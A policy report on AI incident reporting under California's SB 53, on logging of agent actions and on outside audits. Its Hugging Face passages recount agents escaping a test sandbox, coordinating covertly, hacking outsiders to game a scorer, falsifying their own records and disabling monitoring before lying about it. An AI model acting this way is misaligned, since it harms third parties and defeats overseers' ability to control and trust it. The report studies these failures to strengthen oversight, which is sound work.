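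Some legislators seem to have expected SB 53 to cover more incidents. While it was still a bill, a California Senate press release said it would require reports of "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". The final text requires reports of loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, which excludes most of what agents did in 2026.

### What a wider definition would catch

Several people have since proposed widening the law. Newsom's September order told state agencies to recommend a definition that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those large developers had recently reported. On November 18 he released an expert report that calls for more incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

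OpenAI made a narrower proposal in August. It asked California to require companies to monitor models during training or evaluation for behaviour that could get past an outside organisation's security "and compromise the third party's confidential information" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*; also quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This wording concerns what companies should watch for, so legislators would still have to add a duty to report what they find.

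The following table applies three definitions to five real or alleged events and one invented event. The "broad definition" counts any action outside the limits the developer set, whether or not it does harm.

| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's wording | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| An agent gains access to an Australian government health database | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
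| A model sends 20 visa applications to a live government website | No | No | Yes |
| A model gives police a false tip about a murder | No | No | Yes |
| Agents gain administrator access to their own developer's systems | Possibly, if they used deception | No | Yes |
| An agent shuts down a hospital's computers without reading any data (invented) | Not until someone is hurt | Probably not | Yes |

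The visa applications came from an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model did this 20 times across May and August, and Anthropic itself reported it to the government. The false tip to police in Philadelphia and the Australian database appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit against five AI companies.

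OpenAI's wording would have covered the breach that embarrassed the company, but it could miss other incidents. It applies only when an agent threatens both a third party's security and its confidential information, so an agent that destroys data or stops a service without exposing anything confidential might not count. The term "third party" excludes attacks on the developer's own systems, although California's complaint alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The phrase "training or evaluation" might also exclude a finished model that engineers use for their daily work.

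The broad definition, by contrast, would cover too much. Companies would have to report many trivial events, such as an agent opening the wrong folder inside its sandbox. A workable compromise might be to require a report when a model acts outside its limits and either affects a system outside the test environment or interferes with the controls meant to contain it. That would cover every event in the table but not an agent opening the wrong folder.

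Interference with controls deserves its own mention because it can be serious even when it affects no one outside the company. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. Under SB 53, a company in this position has to decide whether its agent was deceptive and whether the deception shows greater catastrophic risk. Under the compromise, the company would only have to establish that the agent had weakened the monitoring.

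### Shortening the deadline to 48 hours

The expert report also recommends cutting the 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. A company that discovered on July 16 that its agents were attacking outsiders would then have to report it by July 18 instead of July 31, which could help protect the next victim.

A shorter deadline probably wouldn't have informed California of the Hugging Face attack much sooner. OpenAI published its first account within days of Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, well within the 15 days allowed. The greater delay came before that announcement. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, and California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI maintains that it didn't know it had lost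 control until Hugging Face told it.

The result therefore depends on what "discovering" means. If a company counts as discovering an incident only when it understands what happened, then a slow investigation delays the report, and a company that never investigates may never have to file one. If the clock starts with any automated alert, officials will receive many false alarms. The European approach seems better than both, because reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger a report.

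A company that reports within 48 hours will also get some facts wrong. In July nobody outside the two companies knew whether the agents had taken customer data, and OpenAI did not publish its fuller account until August 26. The first report should be a brief warning, and companies should have to update it. If California shortened its deadline but left updates optional, officials would get the least reliable report sooner, with no guarantee of a correction.

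The federal government has asked for even faster reporting. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's AI task force said developers must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

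California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting requirement, provided that the federal reporting standard is at least roughly as strict and aims to address catastrophic risk. The federal standard does not have to require a report to California. If the office accepted such a standard, a company could meet its state duty by reporting only to the federal government, and California might depend on federal officials to learn what had happened. But a company that chose this route and then broke the federal guidance would be violating California law, so voluntary guidance would become binding on it.

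### How much goes unreported

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. The yearly report due in January should give the first official account, but under the state's reading of the law, it might show no incidents for a year in which agents attacked several outside organisations.

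The best evidence comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time the state sued on November 16, but had told investigators about more than 80. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had made public at most a third of the incidents it knew about.

The complaint and the Attorney General's office may not use the same definition of an incident. The complaint counts the times OpenAI "lost control of its autonomous AI agents" during testing, while the office has also referred to at least 80 "cyber incidents", which sounds more serious. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one loss of control or as 700. No court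 has yet tested the state's allegations.

OpenAI disputes the suggestion that it hides information. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also said OpenAI had notified affected organisations and published both its own technical report and an independent one it had commissioned, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

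This is a fair point. OpenAI has published more about its failures than most laws require, and a company that published nothing would have no embarrassing gap between two numbers. But the statement, as these outlets quote it, doesn't explain the gap. Some of the missing incidents may be trivial, and OpenAI may still be investigating others. California says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about the full set, so the state can't tell why some are missing either.

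OpenAI's published incident series has the same weakness. Its descriptions of individual cases, including ones that harmed no outsiders, are useful to researchers and other companies. By October 16 the series contained 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), so readers learned about many of them four or five months late. The series also left out the total. The figure of more than 80 was higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Without the total, nobody can tell whether the published cases are the worst ones, a typical sample or mostly those that outsiders would have discovered anyway.

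Victims can also wait months to learn of an incident. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Officials could not look for damage or fix the weakness for at least two months because they didn't know about the breach.

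A 48-hour deadline would have shortened that wait only if OpenAI had discovered the breach well before September. Even then, the report would have gone to California's government. SB 53 does not require a developer to notify the victim of an attack by its model. It lets California's officials share reports with the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. Requiring companies to notify victims directly would have helped Australia much more than a faster report to California.

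Concealment is probably not the main reason for under-reporting. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Some of those companies may have known already, but others seem to have found problems only because they started looking.

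### How low to set the bar

The developers' searches are also a good argument for reporting near misses. Other companies checked their own systems after one had a bad experience, and a report of a failed escape might prompt similar checks before anyone gets hurt. If OpenAI had reported the irregular activity it saw in May, officials could have asked about it two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

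Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of near misses, mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, whereas American civil aviation has a little over 1,000 accidents. Investigators therefore have many more chances to spot a confusing runway sign or a faulty procedure than if they waited for accidents. Operators must report accidents separately, by notifying the National Transportation Safety Board immediately.

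An AI regulator could probably handle a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year and an analyst spent a day on each, those 400 reports would occupy about two full-time analysts. But according to the private lawsuit, companies were investigating "thousands" of cyberattacks and similar events. If they reported 5,000 a year, the regulator would need more than 20 analysts, and the serious cases would be harder to find.

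Companies could instead report serious incidents one by one and send the rest in a monthly table, with the same fields for each incident. These might include the model, the date, the limit the model crossed, how the company noticed, and how long that took. Officials could then see, for example, that escapes through one kind of software had doubled, without reading every case. The main risk is that a company would classify an embarrassing incident as minor, so officials would need the power to ask for the full record behind any row.

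A wider definition would still miss incidents that involve no frontier developer. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting that covers more than these companies, partly because people can run publicly available models on their own computers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from one device to the next) that adapted its strategy as it spread. The company that released the model would usually have no way of knowing that someone had used it this way. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, so officials would mostly have to rely on victims and security researchers. Officials would also need to read reports from the public, which is currently optional under the law.

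### Confidentiality and protection from liability

Companies have good reasons to want their incident reports kept confidential. A detailed report might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed, or a method that criminals could copy. Companies are also likely to be franker in confidential reports than in public ones.

Anonymity works much less well for AI companies than for pilots. NASA can remove a pilot's name and leave a useful account, because thousands of other pilots might have made the same mistake. If California described an unnamed developer whose agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models, everyone would know which company it meant. The yearly report will therefore have to make companies identifiable or leave out most of the useful detail. It would be more honest to name the company and publish a short account once the weakness has a fix, perhaps with a maximum delay so that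 an unfixed weakness can't postpone publication indefinitely.

Aviation also rewards people for reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration generally will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. By contrast, after OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, the state cited the figure in the introduction to its lawsuit. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

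Giving companies full immunity for the incidents they report would go too far. A pilot who admits a mistake has usually risked their own life too, while an AI company can save money by testing carelessly and leave strangers to bear much of the harm. If reporting an incident removed the company's liability for it, the company could keep testing carelessly as long as it reported on time.

Under a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, a plaintiff cannot use a company's report as evidence against it, but can still sue over the underlying conduct and prove the case with other records. California could adopt the same rule and add a heavier penalty for failing to report. A company would then gain little by not reporting an incident if it expected someone to find the other records.

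## Records of what AI agents did

Records of an agent's actions exist only if a computer made them while the agent was running and nobody has deleted them since. An agent that works for days can leave an enormous number of entries on machines belonging to several organisations. Investigators have to find the few that matter, put them in order and decide how far to trust them.

### What an investigator needs

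Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on its servers, and the agent deletes the payroll records. The most basic record is the tool call, meaning the command the model wrote and the response it got back. This would show what the agent deleted, but investigators would need the prompts to tell whether it had disobeyed anyone. The prompts include the user's request, the operator's standing instructions and whatever the agent read while working, since agents sometimes treat a web page or another agent's message as an instruction. The chain of thought might show whether the agent mistook the payroll records for an old backup or knew what it was deleting.

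A list of the agent's permissions would show whether the company had given it access to the payroll or whether it had used someone else's password. Network records would show whether it copied the files somewhere else first. Equipment outside the agent's machine makes these records, so investigators can also use them to check the log of tool calls. To rerun the episode, investigators need the exact model version, scaffold and filters, because a company can change these without changing the product's name. They also need to know who started the run and who could have stopped it.

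Investigators use timestamps to put the entries from these records in order, then match those that describe the same event and look for conflicts. If the agent's log contains an upload at 14:02 but the network equipment recorded no traffic, either the upload failed or one of the records is wrong. This comparison works only if the clocks agree and the agent can't rewrite the log. Each entry should therefore go straight to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change old ones. Cryptography can help prove that nobody else changed them.

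### How two companies pieced together the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company relied on a sandbox to contain the agents, but the agents could still install software through an internal package store called Artifactory. They used the store to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, and then broke into Hugging Face to try to do better on the test.

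Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts linked several signals that together pointed to a break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When the company announced the break-in on July 16, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own systems. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files these agents had stored with an outside service, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account while investigating.

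| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents probe OpenAI's research network | Security alert | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board | Agents' transcripts and messages | Apparently nobody |
| July 9 | Agents start working from a hijacked outside machine | Logs on that machine | Apparently nobody |
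| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face's logs and agents' transcripts | Apparently nobody |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | Hugging Face's logs | Hugging Face |
| July 19 | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's systems | Security alert | OpenAI |
| July 20 | The companies link their investigations | Details that appeared in both companies' records | Both companies |

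Even a simple timeline like this contains disputed dates. Based on a talk OpenAI gave in early August, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to July 16, but OpenAI's later report gives July 17.

Hugging Face's own reconstruction is much more detailed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it recovered about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. Hugging Face worked from logs that the agents had left on the hijacked machine and, according to the security company HiddenLayer, also from its own logs.

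Without the outside logs, a victim that could search only its own internal servers would probably have missed most of the actions on July 9 and 10, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. There were 4,914 of these, or 28 percent of the total, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face also had to correct its first description of how long the attack lasted. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of them inside the company's systems.

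Hugging Face used AI to analyse the logs, and did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also meant it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs anywhere else. A regulator that expects to investigate incidents like this should have such a model ready beforehand.

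### What METR's investigators could and could not establish

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

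The evidence of collaboration is strong. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them used the board, and more than half of those joined the attack. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. Others agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but might produce information for the rest. The researchers could often find the same message on the board, in the sender's transcript and in the recipient's, so these findings don't depend on any single record.

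The first set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI supplied about 285, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers picked messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the set contained about 30 percent of the activity.

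OpenAI then provided a much fuller set. The researchers took 100 random messages and linked 99 of them to an agent in the set, though for six of those they could not find the exact action. A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish 99 percent coverage from 97 percent, but coverage much below 95 percent is unlikely. Regulators could use this method whenever they have a second record that the company did not select.

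The researchers also learned only from the fuller set that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The report would have missed this if the investigation had ended after two days, as OpenAI first planned. Every falsified entry the researchers found was a small and obvious experiment, but they could not rule out more skilful falsifications. They also could not rule out changes to the message board, because agents had gained control of its storage system before OpenAI made the copy.

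In the cases the researchers saw, the agents wrote about falsifying records to fool the scorer, the program that marks the test, but rarely about hiding anything from people. This matters because whether the breach was reportable in California depends partly on whether the agents deceived OpenAI.

The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, with no time for each action, and OpenAI said it could not recover these with the time and computing power available. The researchers therefore estimated them by finding entries where an agent happened to see the real time and spacing the entries in between evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 100 and 10:20 at entry 200, entry 150 would get 10:10.

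To test the method, they hid times they knew and estimated them from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate. Even so, the worst estimate was off by about nine hours, which could make a consequence look like a cause in an attack that took place largely over one weekend. OpenAI could have avoided the need for estimates at almost no cost by recording the time of every action.

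The researchers also had far too much material to read themselves. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts. That model had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart, reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

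Some of the most important questions were outside the investigation's scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the dates the researchers could examine, which excluded the later attack on its own systems. The researchers did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had responded. They also couldn't run experiments on the unreleased research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI's report says the company trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. This training is an obvious possible cause of the behaviour, but nobody outside the company has been able to test that.

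Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI set the questions, could redact the report and could refuse to invite the researchers next time. Wijk and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI agreed to give them a good deal of access, including about a thousand unredacted transcripts and two return visits, but a less willing company could have given them none.

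### Chain of thought as evidence

Motives are hard to infer from actions alone. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face concluded from its reconstruction that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents had decided that their tasks were impossible and expected the scorer to disqualify them unless they appeared to have solved the tasks in the intended way. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

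The evidence for this is only suggestive. The researchers used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 percent seemed mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 percent in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers had little time to check these labels and found the two motives hard to separate.

But the difference affects how to prevent another attack. If the agents were trying to get the solutions, the obvious remedy is to guard the solutions better. If impossible tasks led them to look for ways to cheat, OpenAI should remove those tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible.

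The chain of thought can also show what an agent understood. One agent in the attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A human employee who wrote that before breaking in would struggle to claim they had misunderstood. The researchers also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, and none of them alerted one.

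Even so, the chain of thought a model produces on the way to an answer can leave out whatever tipped its decision. The model may also write differently when it detects that it is being tested. An innocent-looking transcript is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong, though an incriminating passage is fairly strong evidence of a problem. The text can also be hard to understand. Wijk and colleagues published several passages in which they had to mark words whose meaning they were guessing.

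This evidence is also getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

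If that is right, the record will get thinner as models improve, even if no company does anything wrong. Requiring companies to keep chains of thought would still be worthwhile, but officials should expect to learn less from them over time. Relying on actions alone is a poor alternative. The UK institute found that when it told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. It concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

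For now, investigators need both kinds of record. Companies could also publish how well each model performs when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. This would give investigators some idea of how much reasoning might be missing from a short or empty chain of thought.

### The difference between a record and an alarm

A record lets someone find out later what an agent did. It can also help someone stop the agent in time, but only if a person or program checks the entries as they arrive, recognises a problem and alerts somebody with the authority to end the run.

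Anthropic discovered from its own transcripts that some of its test machines had been connected to the internet, but only months later. The transcripts were good enough to establish what had happened, but without an alarm they didn't protect anyone at the time. A much simpler check might have protected people. Before each test, a program could try to open an outside website from the test machine and cancel the run if the site loaded.

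OpenAI's problem was partly different because some of its alarms worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27. According to OpenAI's report, staff traced this to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed the store, staff found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI fixed the weakness and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had noticed it in May.

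OpenAI also says that the monitoring it uses on released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had not applied that monitoring to this test. It can be reasonable to run tests without filters that block dangerous requests, since those filters hide what a model can do. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can alert staff without interfering with the model's answers.

An alarm is also of limited use if the agent keeps working after it goes off. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that on September 20, 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, a run continued for two hours after detection. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on July 11, and at that rate agents could take about 640 actions in two hours.

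OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem, according to CyberScoop. Hugging Face says a serious signal will now reach a staff member within minutes, on any day of the week. Thirty minutes is much faster than several days, but it would still have allowed about 160 actions at the July 11 rate. For the most serious signals, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, it seems better to pause the run automatically and let a person decide whether to restart it.

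After any incident, regulators should ask when the system raised the alarm, when a person read it and when the agent stopped. A long delay before anyone read the alarm suggests that staff were not paying attention or that the message went to the wrong place. A long delay between reading the alarm and stopping the agent suggests that staff lacked the authority, tools or willingness to stop it.

### Linking an agent to its operator

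For about a week after it shut the agents out, Hugging Face had records of thousands of their actions but didn't know who had been running them. An agent identifier would help. This is a code attached to an agent's activity that leads to the company operating it and, through that company's records, to the particular run, the model version and the person in charge. The code need not reveal any of this to the public. A website could note it, like a car's number plate, and leave the authorities to look up the operator.

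OpenAI also had trouble telling its agents apart on the package store, because many runs logged in with the same credential. The company stopped giving this credential to new runs in early July. The agents had a similar problem on their message board, where anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to verify one another's identity and sent 429 signed messages. At the time, OpenAI had not yet noticed that the agents had left the sandbox.

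Identifiers would work best for ordinary mistakes. When an Anthropic model submitted practice visa applications to a live government website, an identifier would have let officials see immediately whom to call. An agent breaking into a system is less likely to carry one. The company's network equipment could attach the identifier to all outgoing traffic so the agent couldn't omit it, but this would fail once the agent routed its traffic through somebody else's machine, as OpenAI's agents did.

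A server name and a storage account eventually connected the two investigations. Requiring each developer to have a contact who promptly confirms whether an account or address is theirs might therefore have helped more than identifiers, and it would cost less. Hugging Face could have sent the same short list of accounts and addresses to every large developer on July 13. This assumes that developers can search their logs quickly, which is another reason to keep them in good order.

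### How long companies must keep logs

Unlike the state laws, the EU's AI Act requires logging, but the rule applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The companies that supply or use it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

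These duties have not yet started. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the duties will not apply to an experiment like ExploitGym, because the Act exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

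Six months could also be too short. OpenAI traces the events behind the breach to May 8, when an agent first tried to misuse the package store. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have erased that day's entries on November 8, eight days before California sued. Anthropic's discovery depended on transcripts that were months old.

Companies can also destroy evidence while fixing a problem. On July 6 OpenAI moved its agents to a fresh copy of the package store. It told METR's researchers that the move had erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI's report says it preserved the old store's data, so the messages may survive, but the researchers saw only one transcript from before the switch. A company has a legitimate reason to wipe a compromised machine quickly, but it should have to make a complete copy first.

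Fifteen state attorneys general later sent OpenAI a letter asking it to preserve its records of the incident, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the letter as a demand for transparency and accountability. Such a request can only protect records that still exist when it arrives. A better rule would require a company to suspend all routine deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

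METR wants companies to go further and log agents' misbehaviour systematically. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that companies would then investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

### Cost, privacy and agents that run elsewhere

Text is cheap to store. A transcript of five million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) takes up 20 megabytes at about four bytes per token, so 50,000 of them would fit on a one-terabyte hard drive. Full copies of network traffic would need much more room, but a company could keep a summary of each connection and save the full contents only for suspicious ones. Reading the material is the expensive part, as METR's $400,000 worth of credits shows. Companies therefore have little reason to delete logs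 to save money, but the cost of reading them is a good reason not to send them all to a regulator.

Privacy is a more serious objection. An agent that handles a person's email or medical appointments leaves a log full of private information, and a large store of such logs would attract thieves. Keeping logs for a long time may also conflict with data protection law, which generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. Internal tests like ExploitGym raise fewer of these concerns because they normally involve no customers. Regulators could therefore reasonably demand fuller logs of tests than of everyday use.

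For everyday use, a company could keep records of times, tools, permissions and model versions for several years, and delete the contents of conversations after a few months unless something had gone wrong. Investigators would lose some evidence of motive in cases that came to light late, but they could still establish what each agent did and when. Companies also worry about trade secrets. OpenAI let METR's researchers read the raw reasoning but allowed them to publish only 30 quotations from it. Limiting publication in this way seems tolerable, provided that investigators can see everything.

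None of this gives a developer records of agents that run on other people's computers. When a business connects a commercial model to its own systems, the developer normally sees the text going in and out of the model, while the business holds the network records and the list of the agent's permissions. An investigator would need both sets of records. From late 2027 the EU will require businesses to keep logs of high-risk systems, but most agents that write code or run errands won't be classed as high-risk.

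If anyone can download a model, its developer may have no records of what agents running on it did. For example, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers for its investigation. If one of its analysis agents had damaged another company's systems, only Hugging Face would have had a full log of the agent's actions. A criminal using the same model would have good reason not to keep a log, and investigators would have to rely on whatever the victims had recorded.

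## How an outside audit works and how much it can establish

Logs help the public only if someone outside the company can read them, which is an auditor's job. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that full audits, as they define them, did not yet exist for frontier developers. Outsiders had completed narrower reviews by then and have completed several more since.

### One audit from start to finish

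Suppose a developer called Larkfield sells a coding agent. A second AI system, the monitor, watches the agent and alerts staff when it tries to get around its permissions. Larkfield claims that the monitor catches at least 95 percent of these attempts, and it hires an outside firm to check.

The two sides first agree on the scope, which here is the claim about the monitor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building the evaluation around claims that evidence could support or refute. The auditor also writes down in advance which tests it will run and which results would count as a failure. Otherwise, it might see that the monitor catches 92 percent of attempts and only then decide that this is good enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope later, because the most serious problem may turn up only after work has begun.

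The access agreement comes next and settles what the auditor can see, for how long, and what it may publish. Auditors often get little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and had to test less than it had planned. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

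The auditor then reads Larkfield's documents, including the monitor's design, earlier test results, incident records and the minutes of the meeting that approved the agent's release. The auditor is looking for contradictions and for questions to ask. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a good example. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and a critique by another Anthropic team, and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny.

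One of these assumptions was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for reasoning about misbehaviour. If it had, an innocent-looking chain of thought might show only that the model had learned what not to write. Anthropic first said that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that this might not have been true, and revised parts of its report. This looks more like an honest mistake than concealment, but Anthropic might not have found it if METR had not asked.

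Interviews show whether staff do what the documents describe. Larkfield's auditor might ask an on-call engineer what happened the last three times the monitor raised an alarm. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers and so could not repeat them, but it managed only one such interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak evidence that there were none.

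The auditor also runs its own tests and keeps them secret so Larkfield can't adjust the monitor to pass them. Suppose the agent makes 200 attempts to get around its permissions and the monitor catches 180, or 90 percent. If the true rate were 95 percent and the attempts were independent, a result this low would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Larkfield's claim is therefore probably wrong, at least for attempts like these.

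The auditor repeats some of Larkfield's tests to check whether the company reported them accurately. If Larkfield reported 40 tests and misreported four, a random sample of eight has about a 61 percent chance of including at least one of the four. A sample of 20 raises that to about 95 percent. The auditor has to choose the sample itself, and even then the audit will not find tests that Larkfield ran but never reported.

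Repetition can also expose honest errors. METR says in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, that Anthropic privately told it about methodological problems in one experiment. The experiment measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and Anthropic thought the true score was probably lower than the one it had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected errors in other experiments.

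Once the auditor has draft findings, the company can correct factual errors in them. Larkfield might reply that the auditor ran 12 of the 20 missed attempts against an old version of the monitor. The auditor can check this and rerun those attempts. If Larkfield instead replies that 90 percent is good enough, the auditor should record the objection and leave the finding unchanged.

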